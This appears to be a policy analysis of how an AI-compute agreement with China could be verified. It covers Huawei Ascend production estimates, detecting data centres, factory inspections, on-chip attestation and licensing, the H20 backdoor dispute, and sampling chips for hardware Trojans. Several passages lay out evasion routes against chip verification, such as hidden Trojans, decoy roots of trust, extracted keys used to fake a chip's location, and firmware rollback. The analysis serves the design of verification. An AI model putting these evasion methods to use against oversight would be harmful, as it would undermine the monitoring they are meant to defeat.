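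The stockpile of foreign HBM is harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues calculate that China acquired 13 million stacks, mostly before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung alone shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of the rules and their enforcement. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million. It then subtracts the memory in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Since only 80% of chips survive packaging in this model, Huawei entered 2026 with

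13,000,000 × 0.80 − (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.80 = 2,800,000 stacks.

After further packaging losses, these would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Changing Huawei's assumed share of the stacks by ten percentage points changes the result by almost half. If Huawei received 90% of the stacks, it had enough left for 410,000 chips, and if it received 70%, only 150,000.

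Smuggled memory adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates the amount smuggled from unusual increases in two distributors' revenue and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. In its model, smuggled HBM met part of Huawei's needs in 2025, which left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that one smuggling route had closed. Wang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still obtaining foreign HBM through third countries.

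Many chips would also be half-finished when inspections began. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. At 1.5 million chips a year, a million would be in production at any moment, and inspectors who recorded only finished chips on the first day would miss them.

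Estimates of finished chips are no more reliable. For 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 Ascend chips, close to Epoch AI's 800,000 but about four times the US Commerce Department's 200,000. The agreement between the first two is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI takes some of its memory figures from SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and colleagues' analysis.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The die figure is close to Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips, but 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 accelerators with two dies each. A declaration under an agreement would have to specify whether its total is in dies or accelerators.

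### How much computing a counting error could hide

An estimate of Chinese production that was accurate to within 20% would be much better than these. It would still leave a large amount of computing unaccounted for. At Huawei's 2026 average of about 0.59 H100-equivalents per chip, a 20% error on 1.5 million chips comes to

300,000 × 0.587 ≈ 176,000 H100-equivalents.

In 90 days, those chips could complete eight training runs of 10²⁶ operations each at 30% of their rated speed, or almost one at 3%. They would fill about 17 data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, or 176 of 1,000 each.

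### Finding data centres from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can find most data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts, but far fewer of the smaller ones. They base this threshold on a small test from 2025, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to identify data centres. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

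Heat is another reason to expect a limit of roughly this size. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and a 10-megawatt site usually removes it with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computers need a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out. These statistics may not hold in China, and even 3% of all small buildings is a large number to check.

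A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Aircraft and drones can photograph such sites in more detail than satellites can, but they also capture only the outside, and China could bar them from its airspace.

Electricity records provide separate evidence of data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but the estimate probably omits many in China. Inspectors would also need Chinese electricity companies to cooperate, and grid records would not cover a site that generated its own power. Sensors that detect vibration, noise and electromagnetic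 emissions can help confirm a suspicion, but only if they are close to the building.

Documents and people can narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has looked only for large data centres, and has found those housing just 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for worldwide. They regard this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

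These judgements all assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

Whether a 10-megawatt limit is good enough depends on how much training the agreement allows. At 30% of rated speed, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than five years for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, about 195 days for 10²⁶, 20 days for 10²⁵ and two days for 10²⁴, the lowest of the proposed limits. Searches from outside could therefore support a high limit on training but not the lowest one, and distributed training would make even a high limit harder to check.

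### How chip efficiency affects detection

Satellite images and electricity records show power use, and an analyst has to infer computing capacity from that. Koopmanschap and Barten convert 10 megawatts into 10,000 H100-equivalents using the power draw of Nvidia's H100 servers. The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt changes in proportion to the efficiency of the chips.

| Computing at the site | Power with H100s | With chips half as efficient | With chips ten times as efficient |
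|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 100 MW | 200 MW | 10 MW |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | 20 MW | 1 MW |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | 2 MW | 0.1 MW |

Inefficient chips are easier to detect because they draw more power for the same computing. Patel and colleagues describe Huawei's hardware as less efficient than Western hardware. If it used twice as much power as H100s for the same computing, a site would reach 10 megawatts with only 5,000 H100-equivalents. The 176,000 H100-equivalents missing from the count would draw 352 megawatts.

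But chips are becoming more efficient. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as its predecessor, Blackwell. If so, work that needs 10 megawatts of Blackwell chips would need less than 2 megawatts of Rubin chips. Huawei reports that LogicFolding cut the power use of its newest phone processor by 41% at equal performance, although Epoch AI notes that Huawei had to run the chip more slowly to save that much. Huawei plans to bring LogicFolding to its Ascend chips in 2030.

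If chips were ten times as efficient as the H100, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would draw 10 megawatts, the same as the smallest sites that Clymer's program could reliably recognise. Such a site could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than three weeks. A factory count does not depend on power use, so it becomes more important as chips become more efficient.

### Would inspecting a few factories be enough?

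Chip factories are much harder to hide than data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could currently build a frontier AI chip factory in secret, because these factories are too large and complex. If an agreement's limits on computing eventually became low enough to make small secret factories useful, they expect those factories would still be easier to find than the data centres the agreement would have to detect.

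China also has few suitable plants. Inspectors at SMIC, Huawei's own factories, CXMT, XMC and the main packaging companies would see most new Chinese accelerators, including those that SMIC makes for Cambricon. They could use the same checks for every designer, without relying on features built into the chips. If the count were complete, the search for hidden data centres would be needed only once, to find chips made before the inspections began.

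The most immediate objection is that China might not let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine sovereignty, commercial secrecy or how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement. Chinese chip companies have a particular reason for secrecy, since the records that would prove compliance could also help Washington choose its next sanctions. CSIS considers SMIC's use of American equipment for 7-nanometre production already illegal under US rules. Beijing would probably want a guarantee that the United States would not use inspectors' findings to tighten export controls, and Washington might be reluctant to give one.

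The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a partial precedent. Under it, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in each other's country and could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Accelerators are far smaller than missiles, so inspectors would need to see production lines and records inside the factory. They would need still closer access to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

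Known factories could produce undeclared chips much sooner than secret ones could. SMIC already makes phone processors and accelerators with the same process. Occasional visits would not show how it divided its wafers between them, so inspectors would have to be present continuously or compare SMIC's records with those of its customers. Judging by the 950PR, a secret producer might not need an HBM plant. It would still need advanced lithography machines, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

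Even perfect access to factories would not account for chips that have already shipped. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of these chips could still be in use when an agreement begins. China would have to declare them, and inspectors would have to check the declaration against other evidence. Some of the best evidence is outside China. TSMC should know how many dies it made to Huawei's design, and Samsung should know how many HBM stacks it sold to Chinese customers, so Taiwan and South Korea could help set an upper limit on the number of Ascends with foreign parts. For chips made entirely in China, inspectors would depend on the records of SMIC, CXMT and Huawei.

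Old chips will become a smaller share of China's computing power as production grows. Huawei's 2025 output, about 530,000 H100-equivalents, would be less than 5% of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make in 2030 under optimistic assumptions. But about 4% of the 2025 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, running at 30% of their rated speed.

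## Do Chinese chips have the security features that on-chip verification needs?

Huawei says its Ascend accelerators have most of the basic security features that on-chip verification would build on. It designed those features to protect customers' models and data from whoever runs the data centre. But an agreement has to deal with an operator that owns the chips, the data and the model and wants to hide what it does with them. The functions that would catch such an operator are mostly still proposals, for Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's. US law also cannot require them in a chip that a Chinese company designs, makes and sells at home.

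### Keys, secure boot and attestation

On-chip verification starts with two keys that the manufacturer writes into the silicon. One is a private key, unique to each chip, which identifies it. The other is the manufacturer's public key, which lets the chip recognise software that the manufacturer has signed. The circuits that hold these keys and run first at power-up are called the hardware root of trust, because every later check relies on them. Manufacturers can write the keys with eFuses, microscopic fuses that can't be restored once blown. Huawei does this in its Kunpeng host CPUs, according to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*.

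With secure boot, the chip uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature on any firmware before running it, and stops if the code has changed since the manufacturer signed it. Old firmware still has a valid signature, so an operator might reinstall a version with a known flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by rejecting any version numbered below a counter that can only go up.

In attestation, the verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it in a report with hashes of the software it has loaded, signed with the private key. The random number shows that the report is new, and the signature shows which chip produced it. If a hash differs from the approved one, the verifier knows that the software has changed, but not what the new software does.

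Confidential computing also keeps the work secret by isolating part of the chip's memory, so that even the data centre's administrators cannot read or alter it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could use this to test each other's models. Both would approve the test code, and the protected area would run only that code, without revealing either side's secrets.

Commercial confidential computing works because the customer can withhold its data until the chip has sent a satisfactory report. An operator that also owns the data can turn the protection off. To verify an agreement, either the chip must be unable to run without reporting, or the verifier must treat unreported hours as possible violations.

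Even an accurate report about the system software does not show which program ran on top of it. Baker and colleagues list identifying that program as an unsolved research problem, because an operator may disguise one workload as another.

### Location from signal delay

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering quickly. The verifier sets up "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip is at most

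200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

from the server. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume 1,500 km.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so if the chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hainan at either speed. A late reply proves much less, because detours and slow equipment also cause delays. GPS cannot replace this test because its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

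*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds timing the most promising way to verify a chip's location. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also prefers timing to inventory software and to inspections by mail or video. It recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects such a system to produce useful leads on smuggling at a significant though feasible cost, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to its shortcomings.

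One weakness, which Scher and Thiergart point out, is that anyone who extracted the private key could fake the chip's location. An operator could put the key in a cheap device beside the landmark server and move the accelerator anywhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

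These schemes aim to catch chips smuggled across borders. Under an agreement with China, the verifier would also have to confirm that chips stay at declared sites within the country. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km is too large for this, since its area is a third the size of China. The verifier would need landmark servers in China, close enough to the data centres for much faster replies. A reply within 1 millisecond would place a chip within 100 km of the server.

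A hidden chip would not respond to the verifier, who would notice only with a complete list of the chips that should respond. That list would have to come from factory records.

### Offline licensing

Unlike location checks, which leave a chip fully usable wherever it is, offline licensing stops a chip from working unless its owner keeps obtaining permission from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a simple design that a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update. The regulator uses a private key to sign each licence, a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations.

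1. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence made out to it, with a higher number than any it has used before and a valid signature from the regulator.
2. If it finds none, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

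Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 670,000 seconds, or 7.7 days.

The record of used licences has to survive a power cut and resist tampering. Petrie suggests storing it in spare eFuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept 7.7-day licences for about two years. To last five years, each licence would have to cover 18 days. With longer licences, a cheating operator could keep using the chip for longer after the regulator stopped issuing it licences, and it could also stockpile them. A chip without enough secure memory could instead send the regulator a new request containing a random number every time it started.

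Petrie's meter measures only how long a chip runs, so the regulator would still need other evidence that the chip's work was legal. But licensing would give inspections more force, because the regulator could stop licensing any chips that inspectors found missing from a declared site.

The design protects best against cheating that an operator could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. Firmware cannot stop someone from tampering with the wires that feed the meter. Petrie expects such physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to perform reliably on many chips. But a government trying to evade an agreement could afford the equipment and would have time to practise.

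### What Nvidia's chips offer

Nvidia's H100 has secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke old keys, according to a company document that Petrie quotes. Petrie concludes that the chip probably has the main features offline licensing needs, although nobody outside Nvidia seems to know how much secure memory is unused. The H100 also supports confidential computing, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

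Nvidia already has software that can help to locate chips. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt the software. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Fleet Intelligence can track processors for US government audits.

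In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could meet them. Foster remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

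Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more credible, at least for tracking customers who cooperate. Customers who try to deceive the system are harder to track, and CSET's more cautious assessment is a better guide to those cases. The association also represents companies whose chips may lack the features that Nvidia's have.

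### What Huawei has published about Ascend

In a white paper on its computing products, Huawei (2025) says its Ascend accelerators have a built-in hardware root of trust, secure boot and remote attestation. A protected area on the accelerator holds the model, the user's data and intermediate results, and the chip clears this memory before another customer uses it. The chip can also produce a signed report on its identity and security status.

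| Feature | Status on Ascend | Possible use in an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and secure boot | Built in, according to Huawei | Keep unapproved firmware off the chip |
| Remote attestation | Supported, according to Huawei | Report the chip's identity and software |
| Confidential computing on an accelerator | Supported, according to Huawei; researchers have also published a prototype | Run jointly approved code without exposing a model |
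| Confidential computing across a large cluster | Planned | Do the same for large training runs |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Planned | Keep signatures secure against quantum computers |

Huawei says its phone assistant, Celia, already runs models in the protected area when a request is too demanding for the phone. That suggests a working product, but the evidence comes from Huawei, which sells it. Huawei attributes the features to Ascend in general and does not say whether the 910C, the 950PR and the 950DT all have them. It also warns that a customer's purchase may not include everything in the white paper.

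Some of the boot and security firmware has passed evaluations under Common Criteria, an international standard for testing security products, at levels 4 and 5 of 7. These certificates are useful evidence that the firmware resists outside attackers, but weaker evidence for a verifier who suspects the manufacturer, because the evaluators work from designs and documents that the manufacturer supplies.

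Huawei also has a method for accelerators that lack confidential computing. Its Kunpeng host CPU can reserve an attached device for one protected virtual machine and block all other access. This resembles Shavit's idea of tying an insecure accelerator to a secure host. But Huawei's method controls only the connection, so an operator could move the accelerator to an ordinary server unless the pairing were made permanent.

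Chips from Cambricon, Hygon and other Chinese designers would need separate assessments. Each company chooses its own security hardware and controls its own signing keys, so Huawei's documents don't show what the other companies' chips can do.

### The Zurich prototype

The most detailed public evidence comes from researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) presented a confidential computing design for Huawei's Ascend chips. *GuardAIn*, also by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, then revised the design and added tests of training. The researchers built the prototype on the Ascend 910A, an early model with 32 gigabytes of memory, by changing its firmware and surrounding software. This took about 2,000 lines of new code and no new hardware.

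The prototype treats the host computer as hostile. Nvidia's version requires the host CPU to have a protected area of its own, but here the user has to trust only the accelerator. A job runs as follows:

1. The accelerator sends the user a signed report on its firmware, and the two agree on encryption keys.
2. The host passes the encrypted model and data to the accelerator without being able to read them.
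3. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to its memory and only then decrypts the contents.
4. The firmware compares the sequence of operations waiting to run with a signed list of what should run. If they differ, it does not start the job.
5. The accelerator encrypts the result before letting the host collect it.

Step 4 is particularly relevant to an agreement because a verifier might use the same check to confirm that a chip ran a declared program and nothing else during that job. The slowdown was small. Generating text with Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters generally took less than 0.1% longer, and training a language model with 162 million parameters took 0.16% longer.

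But the design works for only one user on one chip, not for the thousands of linked chips in a frontier training run. Dhar and colleagues say that most ways of splitting a model across several accelerators would require encrypting the traffic between them. The 910A's links carry 60 gigabytes a second, but its built-in processor cores encrypted at most 6.1 gigabytes a second, and only 1.6 on larger blocks. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the chip would need dedicated encryption hardware. Huawei plans to build encryption and device authentication into Unified Bus, which connects the chips in its newer clusters.

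The prototype also shows why confidential computing is not enough for licensing. An operator can load old firmware onto the 910A. A remote user would see this in the signed report and refuse to send data. But an operator training its own model has no remote user to satisfy, so it could use the old firmware to run the chip without a licence. Offline licensing needs chips that block old firmware, and Huawei does not mention rollback protection in its account of the Ascend root of trust.

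### What US law can reach

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for American chips abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It covered high-performance chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would apply to chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country" (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

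Under that version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". Periodic inspections would satisfy this requirement, so the mechanism need not be built into the chip. Rehman objects that the text does not require inspections to be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The act would not require offline licensing either. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, quotes a clause ruling out any requirement for "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Foster intends to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate.

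Two other bills would affect which chips China can obtain. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and target Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict foreign sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including ASML's.

None of the three bills was law on 4 December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed them the day before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

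Even if all three pass, they cannot put a tracking feature into Huawei's Ascend chips. The Chip Security Act attaches conditions to exports of American-controlled chips, and Huawei doesn't need an American export licence to sell an Ascend to a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The US government can punish Huawei and its suppliers, but those penalties would not add security features to the chips.

Stricter controls might reduce the share of Chinese computing that the United States can track. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, and the AI Overwatch Act would rule out sales of the more powerful Blackwell. Most of China's new chips would then be Chinese. The MATCH Act could slow their production, but the tracking rules still wouldn't cover the chips that Chinese factories made.

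The export rules also don't cover accelerators that stay in the United States, whether they are Nvidia GPUs or custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Under a bilateral agreement, China would want evidence about those chips too, but the Chip Security Act would not provide it. The act would be most useful in third countries, where Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power.

### How long it would take to add the features

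If China joined an agreement, Beijing could order Huawei to add security features that US law cannot require it to add. The quickest way would be a firmware update. For chips with the right security hardware, Petrie estimates that a trial version of offline licensing would take three months to develop and a more robust version six. The update could in principle reach Ascend chips already in use, if those models have rollback protection and enough secure memory.

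Hardware changes take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor alongside existing chips would take one to three years, and building the functions into new chips would take two to five. They think engineers could design and test one kind of add-on processor in less than two years. It would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator, save snapshots of the accelerator's memory and control which other chips the accelerator could communicate with.

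If Huawei began work in January 2027, these estimates suggest that Ascend chips with the new functions would appear between 2029 and 2032. By then, if it keeps to its schedule, Huawei will have released the Ascend 960 and 970, and perhaps its first accelerator with stacked computing circuits. Several years' worth of chips would depend on firmware updates or add-on processors for verification.

Whichever route Huawei took, it would keep the key that signs Ascend firmware, so it could release a second version without the licence check and every Ascend would accept it as genuine. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence. The same rule could apply to firmware, but secure boot would then have to check several signatures, which could mean changing the silicon. Baker and colleagues propose that chip designers adopt openly published, heavily vetted designs for secure boot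 and confidential computing, though rivals might not trust chips built that way.

### Cryptography fixed in silicon

Every mechanism described here depends on digital signatures that nobody can forge. Someone who could forge Huawei's signature could install firmware that omits the licence check. Someone who could forge the regulator's signature could issue unlimited licences, and someone who could forge a chip's signature could make an ordinary computer appear to be an accelerator in another city.

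The algorithms behind these signatures may become insecure while the chips are still in use. Huawei expects traditional algorithms to become unsuitable for long-term protection as quantum computers develop.

Replacing a broken algorithm is easy in some parts of a chip and nearly impossible in others. In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an update can change both the key and the method of checking licences. But the chip has to check the update itself using the manufacturer's public key and a verification procedure, both of which may be permanently built into the silicon. The H100 can revoke a stolen key, but this doesn't help if the algorithm fails, unless the chip already contains an alternative.

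Huawei wrote in 2025 that accelerators would need quantum-resistant algorithms built into the hardware, and described this as future work. Patel and colleagues' estimates imply that Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025. If the fixed part of these chips' boot process uses a broken algorithm, no firmware update could fully repair it. China would have to retire the chips or let inspectors check them by methods that do not depend on the chips' own signatures.

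## Would rival states trust chips and monitors made by each other?

Rival states would probably not trust each other's chips and monitors without inspecting them, and inspectors cannot yet rule out every hidden change to an advanced chip. A signature from a chip is only as trustworthy as the company that designed it and the factory that made it. In 2025 a Chinese regulator raised this problem about an American AI chip, objecting to the kinds of features that on-chip verification would use.

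### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for China. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to control a device or read its data. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The CAC asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, but identified no specific flaw in the H20.

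Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might plant backdoors during design or production. It suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips and operating systems. The White House had also just promised, in a newly published AI plan, to explore location checks for advanced chips.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In early August, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in off-switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Reber did not object to optional monitoring software that customers know about and control.

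Offline licensing, which stops a chip unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission, would not meet Reber's standard. An agreement would make the mechanism public, but the owner would still lose control of the chip. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But if every licence needed American and Chinese signatures, either government could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring both signatures for a shutdown instead would let a country that broke the agreement block its own punishment.

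In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, later said the company assumed no Chinese sales in its forecasts (Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*). Sales resumed for a time, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products in the third quarter of 2026 before stopping shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

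Beijing probably had other motives besides security. China was already refusing most deliveries of the more powerful H200 before Nvidia stopped selling it, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes the refusals to Beijing's wish to build demand for Chinese chips. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the objection came from fear of backdoors and how much from industrial policy, but either could lead China to reject American verification hardware.

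### What an untrusted maker could falsify

An American verifier would have the same problem with signed reports from an Ascend chip. Huawei designs the chip and signs its firmware, and SMIC manufactures it. Beijing could order both companies to help conceal a violation. Baker and colleagues note that hardware security researchers often distrust the factory but trust the designer. A verifier of an international agreement may be unable to trust either.

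Huawei or SMIC could build in a hardware Trojan that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal. The chip would behave normally in tests and later run work without reporting it. Huawei could also include a genuine, openly published root of trust as a decoy while other circuits controlled the chip. Inspectors would therefore have to check how the security circuits connect to the rest of the chip.

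The private key is vulnerable because whoever writes it into the chip can keep a copy and use it to sign false reports. A chip could generate its own key instead, but the verifier would then have to trust the circuit that generated it.

Firmware reports depend on a list of approved hashes. If Huawei supplied the list, the company could include the hash of a malicious version. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides calculate the correct hashes together by simulating an approved start-up in a protected environment. But the first code to run computes its own hash, so a malicious version could report the approved version's hash instead. Inspectors might have to check that code by reading it from the silicon with a microscope.

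A designer could also understate a chip's speed, which would leave computing capacity for undeclared work. Comparing the chip with a known accelerator gives a rough check, but the chip could be designed to slow down during the test. For a more exact measurement, Baker and colleagues propose scanning the chip to find how many operations it can perform per clock cycle, then measuring the clock speed separately, for example from electromagnetic emissions.

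Suppose a chip has 250,000 arithmetic units, each performing two operations per cycle, and runs at 2 billion cycles a second. Its peak speed is

250,000 × 2 × 2 × 10⁹ = 10¹⁵ operations a second,

about the rated 8-bit speed of an Ascend 950. If inspectors found 312,500 units instead, the true peak would be 25% higher, and the declaration would cover only 80% of it. The extra units might have an innocent explanation, since designers often include spares to replace defective ones. Inspectors would have to establish that nobody could switch the spares back on.

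A Chinese operator might fear that an American monitor on its network would leak model weights or trade secrets. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can protect its own equipment by buying from suppliers it trusts, or by running the same calculation on devices from different suppliers, but neither precaution reassures the operator. Both sides would need to inspect the monitor, which is easier if it is small and simple. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a monitor that does not require both sides to trust any one processor.

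### Open designs, scans and joint production

If a company publishes a chip's design, engineers from both countries can search it for backdoors. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated part of this process on NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has made public. They used language models to analyse a module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the chip. In simulation, they sent the module 31 requests. It forwarded 30 to working parts of the accelerator without checking the sender's authority, and the other went to an unused address.

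Hasan and colleagues do not conclude that finished chips are insecure, because circuits outside the module might block unauthorised requests. A security review therefore has to cover each module and the connections between modules. A deliberate backdoor would be harder to find than a missing check, because its designer would try to disguise it.

Huawei and Nvidia would be reluctant to publish their full designs. Baker and colleagues suggest the loss may be smaller than it appears because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs. Publishing only the security circuits would be easier but wouldn't solve the decoy problem.

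Even a flawless published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. To check, inspectors can take a finished chip apart, photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the declared layout, the map of every transistor and wire. They must also confirm that the layout implements the circuit that engineers reviewed. Companies already use these techniques to investigate faults and patent disputes, but Baker and colleagues list reliably comparing scans with design files as an open research problem.

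Scanning a modern chip is slow because it can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could speed this up by examining a different layer in each of many copies, or by scanning only the security circuits. They could also re-run the design software to reproduce the layout, but this can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a modern design, and the software may not give the same result twice.

In joint production, the parties would also supervise the manufacturing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses locking factory equipment to an agreed design, having someone other than the manufacturer test the chips, and fully imaging random samples. It focuses mainly on a "guarantee processor", a device attached to an accelerator that could make verifiable claims about the accelerator's behavior. Jointly making a small processor of this kind would be much less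 intrusive than putting American supervisors in charge of SMIC's Ascend production.

### How many chips would inspectors have to destroy?

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose a fraction *p* of the chips contain an alteration and inspectors choose *k* chips at random. Each choice has a probability of 1 − *p* of being an unaltered chip, so the probability that the sample contains at least one altered chip is

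1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 gives

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

This result depends on the fraction of chips altered and barely on the total number, provided the total is much larger than the sample. The following figures assume a stock of 1.5 million chips, roughly Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

| Share altered | Altered chips | Chance that 300 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
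|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 26% | About 3,000 |
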